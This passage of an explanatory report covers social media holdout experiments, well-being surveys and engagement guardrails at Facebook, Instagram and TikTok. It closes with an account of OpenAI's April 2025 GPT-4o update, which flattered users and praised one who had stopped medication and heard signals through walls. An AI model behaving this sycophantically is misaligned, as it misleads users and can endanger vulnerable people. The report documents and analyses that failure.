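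Meta's experiment has a similar limit because it can only measure what happens when one person stops seeing ads while nearly everyone else still sees them. If Facebook removed ads for everyone, the posts available to show users and even the prices of the advertised products might change.

Influence between the groups usually reduces a real difference, so a finding of harm is more informative than a finding of no difference. A company can't dismiss a bad result just by pointing to that influence. A result near zero could mean either that the changes did nothing or that they affected everyone. A company could separate the groups better by holding back a whole city or country, but it would have far fewer units to compare, and local events could distort the results.

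Chatbots would have less of this problem because most conversations are private, so a person on the old version rarely sees the new version's replies to other people.

### The cost of waiting a year

People in holdouts miss out on improvements, as Ash's developers objected, and most never know it. Moehring and colleagues limit the harm by making an exception for urgent protections, and each person need spend only a year in the group. Nobody knows, also, whether the year's changes are improvements until the experiment ends.

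The financial cost depends on what the company withholds. Facebook earned an average of $3.18 per user per month in early 2022, so giving up all of that revenue for a million people would cost about $38 million a year. A frozen version would still carry ads, so the company would lose only the extra revenue from a year of changes, though it would also have to pay to maintain two systems. Small companies would have a harder time, because a holdout of 19,000 people is a tiny fraction of Facebook's users but nearly a fifth of the users of an app with 100,000.

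A year is a long time to leave a harmful change in place. The platform would have retention figures after one month and six months and could act on them, but the proposal doesn't require it to. The delay is worse for chatbots because their models change often.

A year is too short to measure slow harms, and restarting the holdout every year can hide them completely. Suppose a platform launches changes evenly throughout the year, each like the made-up one in the earlier worked example, which raises activity by 0.4% at first but eventually lowers it by 0.6%. By the end of December, the January launches have started to reduce activity, but the later ones are still raising it. The average effect is a gain of 0.03% per change, so the platform reports a small success.

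In January it freezes a new snapshot, which already includes all of last year's changes. People in the new holdout lose patience at the same rate as everyone else, so the comparison shows no difference. Each of these changes will eventually lower activity by 0.6%, but no annual report will include that drop.

The platform could solve this by keeping each group for two or three years while starting a new one every January. The proposal allows this because twelve months is only the minimum, and Moehring and colleagues describe holdouts that run for years as best practice. But the platform would then have to maintain several old versions at once, so the auditor would have more to check and the company would be more likely to neglect one of them.

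### The closest existing laws

As of late 2026, no law, regulator or settlement appears to require a company to run long-term holdouts. Minnesota came closest with a disclosure rule. The Minnesota Legislature's *325M.33 Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires a platform to publicly describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users and to publish how each version affected users' viewing of, or engagement with, three kinds of content: posts that users call high or low quality, posts that do or don't match their stated preferences, and posts that break the platform's rules.

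This would give the public the detail about individual experiments that the Knight-Georgetown proposal leaves out. But the law sets no minimum length for an experiment and doesn't require results on retention or well-being. A platform could comply by publishing thousands of two-week tests that are too short to reveal harms that develop slowly.

The law took effect in July 2025, according to the Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’*, but the technology trade group NetChoice had challenged it in federal court. NetChoice argues that a platform's ranking decisions resemble a newspaper's editorial choices and that forced disclosure violates the First Amendment. MediaPost reported that Minnesota's attorney general had agreed not to enforce the law against NetChoice's members until the court ruled on the group's request to block it. Legislators kept the rule on experiments when they amended the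 law in 2026, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*.

A federal law based on the Knight-Georgetown proposal would probably face the same objection. Its supporters could answer that it requires less, because platforms would publish only combined results and wouldn't have to describe what they had changed.

The European Union gives researchers access to experiments instead of requiring companies to publish them. Since October 29, 2025, qualified researchers have been able to request internal data from very large online platforms (Agence Europe, *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data*, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *Data Sharing and the Delegated Act of Europe's DSA* notes that the draft rules explicitly mentioned A/B tests. These researchers must belong to a research institution, study what the law calls "systemic" risks to society, and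 make their results available to the public for free (European Commission, 2025). They could request the results of a long holdout that a platform had already run, but they can't require a platform to run one.

Chatbots mostly fall outside these measures. The Knight-Georgetown proposal covers recommendations on services such as social media, search engines, streaming and games. Minnesota's law applies to services where people share content for purposes such as social interaction, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *325M.31 Definitions*. It probably doesn't cover a stand-alone chatbot, though it might cover tests of a chatbot inside Instagram. The European rules apply to very large platforms and search engines, so they would cover a chatbot only if regulators classified it as one or the other.

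## Facebook's 2018 feed change and the limits of well-being surveys

The Knight-Georgetown proposal would have platforms survey the people in their holdouts. Facebook did so in 2018, after a feed change that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said would improve users' well-being. It surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with the new feed and those without it. A survey of that size can rule out a large average effect, but it can easily miss serious harm to a small share of users.

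### A score for meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Facebook began to favor posts that it expected to produce "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, wrote that the aim was to help people connect more with each other and consume less media in isolation. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) had given the reason a month earlier, which was that people's health and happiness depend heavily on their relationships.

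The company also had a business motive. Citing internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. Zuckerberg told the public to expect people to spend less time on Facebook.

Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how Facebook scored interactions. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a comment of more than a few words 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's angry comment was therefore worth 9 points, compared with 0.3 for a stranger's like. To help set these weights, Facebook had asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what kinds of feedback they found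 meaningful to give and receive. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, objected that the company didn't appear to have asked about the content of posts or comments.

In tests from August 2018, the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day, which was what the business needed. The leaked documents give conflicting evidence about time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, while Metz cites a 2019 note that time spent looking at the feed rose.

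### What Facebook's surveys found

The 100,000-person survey compared users who had the new ranking with a group that went without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who report the result from a leaked document, also cite a 2018 holdback test in which the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. They don't say whether the two results come from the same survey. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a leaked file on surveying a 2018 ranking holdout and another on a survey about individual comments, so Facebook evidently tried several kinds of question.

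A 0.5% increase is tiny. If 30% of people had given the top answer before, a 0.5% increase in their number would bring the share to 30.15%. If the figure instead means half a percentage point, the share would rise to 30.5%. A survey with 50,000 people in each group would probably miss even that, because it can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more.

In large samples, the shift to MSI also had no significant effect, or a barely significant one, on whether people said they were satisfied with their feed, found it relevant or thought it showed them the people who mattered to them. A 2020 document concluded that sentiment metrics, which measure how people feel about Facebook, were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions."

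Yet in the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. Both findings can be true, because a holdout compares two groups at the same moment and can miss a change that affects both. Publishers and political parties had begun writing angrier posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking. People in the holdout could see those posts too, as people on Twitter's chronological feed could. Repeated surveys of all users can detect a decline that affects everyone, but they can't show that the ranking caused it.

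Facebook responded faster to a loss of users than to complaints about quality. In April 2018 it found that the new ranking, based on "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), was reducing the number of daily users of its Android app in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video.

Two years later, Facebook was using MSI, a metric it had introduced in the name of well-being, as a guardrail for engagement that limited other changes. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook had already removed it for political and health posts. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

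### No harm found and harm ruled out

A company could instead use well-being as the guardrail. Passing Spotify's guardrail test, which Schultzberg and colleagues call a non-inferiority test, would rule out a loss larger than the company tolerates. A laxer test, which they call a deterioration test, only checks for a statistically significant fall, so passing it would show only that the company found no harm.

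Suppose 50,000 people in each group answer a well-being question. If we measure the answers in standard deviations (SD), the difference between the groups has a standard error (its typical chance error) of √(2/50,000), or about 0.0063 SD. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far, or 0.012 SD, on either side of the estimate.

If the estimated effect is −0.005 SD, the interval runs from −0.017 to +0.007. It includes zero, so a deterioration test would not detect harm. The interval also rules out a loss greater than 0.02 SD, which is enough for a company that tolerates a loss of that size, but a company that tolerates only 0.01 SD would have to survey more people or abandon the change.

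Facebook's finding of "no difference" was fairly informative about the average. If Facebook had 50,000 people in each group and an estimate close to zero, it could rule out an average loss of more than about 0.012 SD.

The loss a guardrail allows has to be small because the effects are small. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes usually move broad attitudes, such as well-being and political polarization, by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. A guardrail that allowed a loss of 0.05 SD would let nearly every ranking change through if enough people answered the survey.

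People's well-being can still be changed. *The welfare effects of social media* describes a trial, drawn from 2,844 American Facebook users, that randomly assigned some people to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Their reported well-being rose, but leaving Facebook for a month is a far bigger change than seeing its posts in a different order.

Companies also need a rule for surveys that are too small. Airbnb applies three guardrails to its experiments, according to InfoQ (2021). They cover the size of the estimated loss, whether a loss is statistically significant, and whether the experiment has enough statistical power, meaning a good enough chance of detecting a real effect. Without the power requirement, a team could pass a deterioration test by surveying too few people to detect a decline.

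Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem, since they can block harmless changes when there is too little data. Schultzberg and colleagues consider ten independent guardrails, each with an 80% chance of passing a harmless change. Such a change has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of passing all ten. Under their correction, each test would need about 98% power, which takes more than twice as many users. This gives a team a reason to drop its noisiest guardrail, which is likely to be the well-being survey.

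### How an average hides serious harm

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of answers a survey needs. For an effect of *d* standard deviations, the number in each group is:

n = 16/d²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. An estimate has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8 × √(2/n), and solving for n gives 15.7/d², which statisticians round up to 16/d².

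A survey with 50,000 people in each group can reliably detect an effect as small as 4/√50,000, or about 0.018 standard deviations. The survey is therefore very sensitive if a change affects everyone equally.

Suppose a change harms 2% of users by 0.3 SD each and does nothing to the rest. On a ten-point life-satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, each harmed user drops by 0.6 points, but the average over all users falls by only 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 SD. Detecting that drop takes 16/0.006², or about 444,000 answers in each group. A survey with 50,000 per group would miss the harm about five times in six.

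The harm to each affected person could be even larger. At that sample size, a result of exactly zero would not rule out an average loss of up to about 0.012 SD. An average loss of 0.012 SD would result if 2% of users each lost 0.6 SD and the rest were unaffected.

If the company knew who the affected people were, it could survey them alone and would need only 16/0.3², or 178 answers in each group. That is 2,500 times fewer. Even a rough guess about who is at risk helps enormously:

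| Who answers the survey | Share of them harmed | Average effect | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 2% | −0.006 SD | 444,000 |
| A group at higher risk | 20% | −0.06 SD | 4,400 |
| Only the people harmed | 100% | −0.3 SD | 178 |

The savings are so large because the number of answers needed falls with the square of the share harmed. If that share is ten times higher, the average effect is ten times larger and the survey needs one-hundredth as many answers.

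A survey the size of Facebook's would already include enough affected people, since 2% of 50,000 respondents is 1,000 and only 178 are required. Identifying them is difficult because analysts need to use information from before the change, such as age, earlier answers or how much people used the app at night. If they select people who became heavy users afterward, the change will have influenced who is in each group, and the comparison won't be fair.

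Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a change has no effect and a company checks 20 separate groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% threshold. The company can correct for this by using a 0.25% threshold, which raises the number of affected people it needs in each group from 178 to about 340, still a small survey.

The specialists at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop disagreed about how often ranking changes affect subgroups differently. Some said that large differences by country, age or amount of use were frequent on several platforms. Others thought that most ranking changes had similar proportional effects on nearly everyone. But even the same proportional effect can do more damage to some people than others, because their starting points differ. YouTube's engineers have worked on a change to reduce how much "unhealthy"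 content the 5% most exposed users watch.

A company can also detect small losses more easily by measuring their combined effect. Suppose that ten changes each lower average well-being by 0.01 SD and that the losses accumulate. A separate survey for each change would need 160,000 answers per group. A single survey comparing users who received all ten changes with a long-term holdout that received none would need only 1,600 per group, because the difference would be 0.1 SD.

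### Narrower questions

One platform at the workshop summed up its experience as "a narrow scope works." A platform can reduce how often teenagers receive unwanted contact from strangers and see the result in a survey, but raising their general well-being is quite difficult.

A survey can detect a drop in a specific harm with far fewer answers than it would need to detect the resulting gain in general well-being. Suppose a change lowers the share of people who say someone bullied them in the past week from 5% to 4.5%. A survey needs about 29,000 answers per group to detect that. If each person spared the bullying gains 0.3 SD in well-being, the average gain is 0.0015 SD, and a survey of general well-being would need about 7 million answers per group to detect it. Work, health and family all affect general well-being, but most of that variation doesn't affect answers to the bullying question.

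Meta has used questions of this kind in its TRIPS survey, which asked people on Facebook and Instagram whether they had experienced bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. In 2020, Instagram compared users with a holdout group and found that recent changes had made self-reported bullying less severe but no less common. When Instagram hid like counts, people's answers to a question about negative social comparison changed, but their general well-being did not.

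But somebody has to think of the right question first, since a survey about bullying will not detect that a change is making people sleep less. Broad questions cover harms nobody anticipated, but they need far more answers. As a compromise, one platform suggested asking people about their last session on the app, which is narrower than asking about their lives but broader than asking about a post.

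Item-level surveys ask about a single post or video, for instance whether it was worth the person's time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used them. Because the app shows the question to a random sample, the answers don't come mainly from the few people who do most of the liking and commenting, although people can still decline to respond. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

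Survey answers depend heavily on wording. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" On five-point scales, people mostly choose 4 or 5, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" through three levels of good to "absolutely outstanding."

An item-level survey can show that people regret watching a video. It is less suited to detecting harm from the total amount they watch, because someone can be satisfied with each of 200 videos and still wish they had gone to bed.

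### Survey predictions in the ranking formula

A company can't ask every user about every post, so it trains a model to predict how they would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in answers. The company can still use these predictions to decide what billions of people see, because small improvements add up over many posts.

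Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta in *Retentive Relevance*. They asked people in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the app for more posts like the video it had just recommended. They received 63,708 answers, some about videos people had skipped. They asked other users whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests.

The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day. Their model was right 78% of the time using past behavior and other data. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, but adding either of the other answers made no significant difference.

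For ranking, they estimated the probability *p* that a user would say "likely" or "very likely", and adjusted each video's score:

- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed boost, α
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise, leave the score alone

In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026. People reported 1.36% less content and marked fewer videos "not interested". The 2025 version of the paper presents the question as a way to capture long-term value. In the 2026 version, Bakhshi and colleagues describe the outcome more modestly as "short-horizon" retention, which fits a two-week test.

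In January 2026, Meta described a related system for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. The system asks a random sample of users to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Facebook's earlier rules for guessing people's interests were right 48.3% of the time when they predicted a match. The new model raised this to 63.2%. The system modestly boosts videos with a high predicted rating and moves down those with a low one. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

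Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?" *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of video views and that users answer it less than 2% of the time. That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views, while every view produces data on watch time. The answers would have almost no influence on a single model trained on all the data, so the engineers gave the survey its own part of the model, which clicks and watch time can't alter. They also added a training objective that pushes the main ranking to place satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones.

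In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, the "satisfied" measure increased by 0.93% and 0.53% and the "dissatisfied" measure fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose in both.

### When the same survey trains the feed and judges it

These systems use people's own opinions, which is better than guessing them from clicks. But Meta's Reels test and Kuaishou's test both judged the new ranking partly by the same survey used to train it. A rise in the ratings shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that users are better off.

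Suppose a person's survey answer adds together how much a video benefits them and how pleasant they feel in the few seconds after watching it. A model trained on these answers will favor videos that raise either one. If it favors videos that raise the pleasant feeling by 3 points and lower the benefit by 1, ratings go up by 2. A guardrail on those ratings would pass the change, although it has made users worse off in the way the guardrail was meant to prevent. Before any model was trained on the answers, such videos might have been rare enough for the ratings to be a reasonable measure of benefit.

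Training on half of the survey respondents and evaluating on the other half doesn't solve this. It shows that the model has not simply learned the quirks of the first half, but both halves answered the same question, so the evaluation can't detect problems that the question misses. An independent guardrail needs a different question, ideally asked at a different time, that engineers never use in training. For example, if a feed is trained on how well videos match people's interests, the company could ask people the next morning whether they stayed on longer than they meant to.

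Companies can weaken the guardrail before any training begins through their choice of survey questions. Bakhshi and colleagues favored the question that best predicted whether people would return. Someone who watches compulsively could honestly answer "very likely", and the feed would show them more of the same. The researchers found that the answers overlapped little with signals such as likes, so the question adds information, but much of its value to the company comes from predicting retention. Li and colleagues checked their question by showing that satisfied people also engaged more with the video. A question that revealed widespread dissatisfaction with the videos people watch longest would have failed that check.

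Some other results are more reassuring. Reports of bad content fell in the test by Bakhshi and colleagues, and violations of Facebook's rules fell by 0.34% in the Reels test. The surveys didn't ask about either, so the changes probably improved more than survey scores. None of the three tests reported a measure of people's well-being or of how they felt about the time they spent.

Later tests at Kuaishou reported on user satisfaction without including answers to the company's questionnaire. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) and *DrEM* (2026) each add a new method to the system that Li and colleagues built, and each claims gains in "user satisfaction metrics". The metrics they list are seven-day retention, time in the app, videos watched, and actions such as likes and follows.

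## When safety features had to protect engagement at Instagram and TikTok

When a company uses engagement as a guardrail, as Facebook did with MSI, a team building a feature to improve well-being has to show that it won't reduce use of the app too much. Lawsuits have revealed how Meta handled hidden like counts on Instagram and how TikTok judged its screen-time prompts for teenagers.

Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that state governments quote in their complaints. The quotations are probably accurate, but the states chose them to win a case and wrote much of the explanation around them. Both companies reject the accusations.

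### Instagram's test of hidden like counts

Instagram normally shows how many people have liked a post. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023), which sued Meta over harm to young users, quotes company researchers who were "confident of a causal link" between seeing these counts and comparing oneself with others. Instagram tested two ways of hiding the counts, under the name Project Daisy. "Pure Daisy" hid them on everyone's posts except the user's own, while "Popular Daisy" left them visible on certain accounts with many followers. Both versions reduced negative social comparison. Pure Daisy worked better, and the benefit grew over time, according to an internal document.

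Cunningham and colleagues report that hiding likes reduced the reported incidence of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. If 20% of users had reported such comparisons before, a 2% fall would bring the share to 19.6%. Surveys of general well-being are too noisy to detect the effect of such a small change, so the second finding is only weak evidence that hiding likes didn't affect well-being.

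Meta's researchers treated a reduction in negative comparison as an improvement in well-being in itself, so they had a reason not to wait for that evidence. They recommended launching Daisy in October 2020. One document described it as a rare change that could improve well-being for almost everyone. That claim is hard to reconcile with a 2% fall, unless many people felt slightly better without changing their survey answer.

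### The cost to engagement

Meta did not launch Daisy as the default, and in late 2020 it stopped funding the team behind it. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, the reasons given in internal documents were that Daisy had "impeded with other agendas" and would have "non-trivial revenue impacts". The state's lawyers identify those agendas as time spent and long-term retention, in their own words rather than in a quotation.

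Meta's public explanation was that Daisy had been less effective than it hoped. Massachusetts calls this false. Both reasons could have contributed, since a company is more likely to reject a small benefit when the downside is substantial. But the researchers recommended the launch after seeing the results, so a disappointing benefit can't be the whole explanation.

Lost revenue counted against Daisy, but the complaint gives no figure for it or for the largest loss Meta would have accepted. We therefore don't know whether Meta had set a limit in advance, as Spotify does for its guardrails, or weighed the loss afterward. If a company publishes a limit, a team can redesign a feature to meet it. Otherwise the team has to guess how much harm to engagement its managers will accept.

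Massachusetts describes a similar decision about recommendations. Meta tested changes that produced "a meaningful drop" in young users' exposure to harmful posts, but a document noted "a clear engagement cost". The state alleges that Meta rejected the changes for that reason. Here too, the complaint gives no figure for the lost engagement.

The evidence that engagement was the motive is weaker for filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Meta staff proposed banning these filters after consulting 21 independent experts, who generally agreed that the filters were a cause for concern. An Instagram vice president acknowledged that a ban would affect usage metrics. Zuckerberg rejected the ban in April 2020, but he said this was because people clearly wanted the filters and he had seen no data showing they were harmful. Whatever part engagement played, the people who wanted the ban had to show that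 the filters were harmful, and expert opinion was not enough.

### How the default decided the result

Meta let users hide like counts instead of hiding them for everyone. Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had talked publicly about hiding likes, and employees complained that he had "all but promised" it. The state says Meta offered the option to save face. An employee wrote in an October 2020 email that most users would never change the setting, so a decision not to launch Daisy, the project to hide like counts, meant that the setting should be off by default.

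According to an internal document from August 2021, 35% of people left like counts hidden when the feature was on by default, but only 0.72% hid them when they had to turn it on themselves.

Suppose that Instagram has 100 million users, that 20 million of them compare themselves unfavorably with others, and that hiding likes helps only the people who have the setting on. If those people are typical, the 2% reduction produces these results:

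| How Instagram offers the feature | Share with likes hidden | People spared a negative comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden for everyone, with no choice | 100% | 400,000 |
| Hidden unless the user turns counts back on | 35% | 140,000 |
| Visible unless the user hides them | 0.72% | about 2,900 |

The loss of engagement would shrink in roughly the same proportion. An optional feature can easily pass an engagement guardrail because hardly anyone uses it. Meta's researchers had warned that this version was "highly unlikely to be useful".

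When Daisy hid like counts by default, 65% of people turned it off. If the people in the two conditions were similar, about two-thirds actively wanted to see the counts, fewer than 1% actively wanted to hide them, and the remaining third kept whatever setting they had. Meta could reasonably say that it was following the majority by leaving the counts visible. But people may want to see the counts and still feel worse for it, so a company can't learn from their choice of setting which version is better for them.

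Low use of an optional setting was to be expected. Most platforms at the workshop behind the report by Cunningham and colleagues said that at most a few percent of users adjusted their ranking controls. One platform had increased participation as much as tenfold by making a control easier to find or prompting people to use it. A tenfold increase would have brought Daisy to about 7%, still far below the 35% it reached as a default.

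### "Take a Break" and the choice of figure

Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, launched in 2021, suggests that users pause after a set time. As with Daisy, users first had to turn it on. NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta in child safety* (2026) reports that only 1.8% of teenagers used the feature at one point, according to an internal document that lawyers for several states showed Mosseri in August 2026. Around the launch, Mosseri had written publicly that more than 90% of the feature's users kept it on. If both figures applied at the same time, about 1.6% of teenagers turned the feature on and kept it on.

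Mosseri confirmed that Meta had never disclosed the lower figure. He testified that the reminders had helped much less than Meta had hoped, but that the company had introduced many other features and needed "many things that add up". Meta turned the reminders on by default for teenagers in late 2024, a year after the states sued.

Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that he was unsure the 1.8% figure was accurate, according to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*. When the judge asked for the highest share of users the feature had reached, Fogu did not know. A former Meta data scientist called the adoption rate "very low and disappointing".

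A reminder that gets teenagers to stop scrolling may look good or bad depending on which measure of engagement the company protects. Instagram's top data scientist told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that the goal was more "sessions" by teenagers, not more time, although time had also been rising, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. Suppose a teenager who would have scrolled for an hour sees a reminder, stops after 30 minutes and comes back later for ten. Time spent falls from 60 minutes to 40, but sessions rise from one to two. The reminder would fail a strict guardrail on time but help meet the goal for sessions.

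### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

More is known about how much engagement TikTok was willing to lose. The company built a tool that, by default, prompts teenagers after 60 minutes of use in a day. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that, according to Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok, the company planned to "revisit the design" if the tool reduced teenagers' time in the app by more than 10%. Parts of the lawsuit became public in October 2024 although they were under seal.

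In TikTok's experiment, the tool reduced average use by 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. TikTok would have accepted a 10% reduction, about seven times as large. Even then, the average teenager would have used the app for 97.7 minutes a day, almost 40 minutes past the prompt.

According to the complaint, TikTok judged the tool by three success metrics, and reducing teenagers' screen time was not one of them. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". In the terms of Spotify's guardrail test, public trust was a success metric and time spent was the guardrail, with a maximum loss of 10%. If teenagers had ignored the tool, it would have passed that guardrail, and favorable newspaper coverage could still have made it a success.

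Louisville Public Media (2024) quotes Kentucky's complaint that the decrease was far smaller than TikTok "expected and had approved as acceptable", yet the company did not redesign the tool to make it more effective. The rule the state describes required a redesign only if the decrease was too large. If TikTok had also required a decrease of at least 5%, or about five and a half minutes, the same result would have required a redesign.

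The prompt may still have helped some teenagers. If 5% of them cut their use by half an hour and the rest ignored it, the average would fall by 1.5 minutes. The published excerpts don't include a separate result for the heaviest users.

Other documents suggest TikTok had reason to expect a prompt to have little effect. The Hawaii Attorney General (2025) quotes the company's view that its younger users "do not have executive function to control their screen time". If that is right, a reminder leaves the decision to stop to the users least able to make it. Connecticut Public (2024) reports that an executive described the time-limit tools as a good talking point.

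TikTok responded that Kentucky's complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", according to Newser's *TikTok Docs Show Fast Addiction, Stripping Teens*. The full record might contain a later experiment or a discussion of why TikTok chose 10%. Unless such documents appear, the limit and the success metrics remain Kentucky's account of TikTok's plans.

### What juries and judges have decided

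In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury voted 10–2 for a 20-year-old woman who said Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. Ta Nea's *Ηττα* (2026) reports that jurors awarded her $4.2 million from Meta and $1.8 million from YouTube, and found that Meta had deliberately designed an addictive product. Meta had blamed her upbringing and offline problems. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Women gasp, men yawn and laugh* (2026).

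As part of YouTube's defense, its lawyer told the jury that the plaintiff had spent little more than a minute a day using the features in dispute (Duffy and Delouya, 2026, *What social media addiction looks like*). The figure came from her logged-in account, and her own lawyer answered that she had often watched without logging in. A company that measures teenagers' use by account would also miss time spent logged out, so a product could pass a guardrail on excessive use even if their total use was much higher.

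The Los Angeles verdict concerned the design of the products and one person's injuries. It does not establish why Meta left like counts visible or how much engagement it would have been willing to lose. In a separate case over harm to children, New Mexico won a $375 million jury verdict against Meta and a further $567 million to remedy the damage, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026). In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, a federal judge also refused to throw out a Kentucky school district's claims against Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap before trial, without deciding whether the claims were true.

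The trial at which Mosseri testified ended in a settlement on August 26, 2026, before the jury reached a verdict. Meta agreed to pay the states at least $12 billion over ten years and admitted no wrongdoing. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the company must hide like counts from teenagers by default, and that only a parent can turn them back on. This goes further than Pure Daisy because it also covers teenagers' own posts, and Meta must do it even if engagement falls.

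The settlement replaces reminders with a firmer time limit. After two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, teenagers lose access to most features unless a parent has relaxed the limit. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count toward the total. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use and give an independent auditor separate results for those whose average use reaches those levels. If a pause doesn't work, Meta can still leave it unchanged as long as it assesses the results, considers changes and documents why it rejected them.

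Meta argues that limits on its own apps have only a limited effect because teenagers will move to another app, and it has called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. The risk of losing users this way also gives a company a business reason to protect engagement when its competitors do. The settlement addresses this risk by lowering the limit to 60 minutes per app, with a total of two hours across Meta's apps, if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent obligations. Teenagers on TikTok, who averaged 107 minutes a day with the prompt in place, would then lose access after an hour unless a parent allowed more.

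## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Instagram and TikTok judged safety features partly by how much the features reduced engagement. In April 2025, OpenAI instead had to decide whether to release a new version of ChatGPT that users liked in an A/B test, when the main evidence against it was the unease of some of the company's own testers. OpenAI released it on April 24 and 25, then began withdrawing it on April 28 because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

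### How OpenAI chose HH

In early 2023, ChatGPT's product team began tracking how often people used the chatbot. This was controversial at OpenAI, which had judged its work by how impressive its demonstrations were. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the update's launch from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

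Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o, each using a slightly different method to improve its science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and gave those to some users in an A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred the replies from a version known inside the company as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

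Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back a version with good test results, and says it went ahead because of the positive signals from users who had tried the model.

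The public heard little about the personality change. The April 25 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved intelligence and personality. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), Altman also admitted that it still "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise.

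Complaints began at once. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other replies were more dangerous. When a user reported giving up medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the system prompt to quickly reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring GG, the version from late March. The switch took about 24 hours.

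### A new reward for thumbs-up ratings

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, it wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

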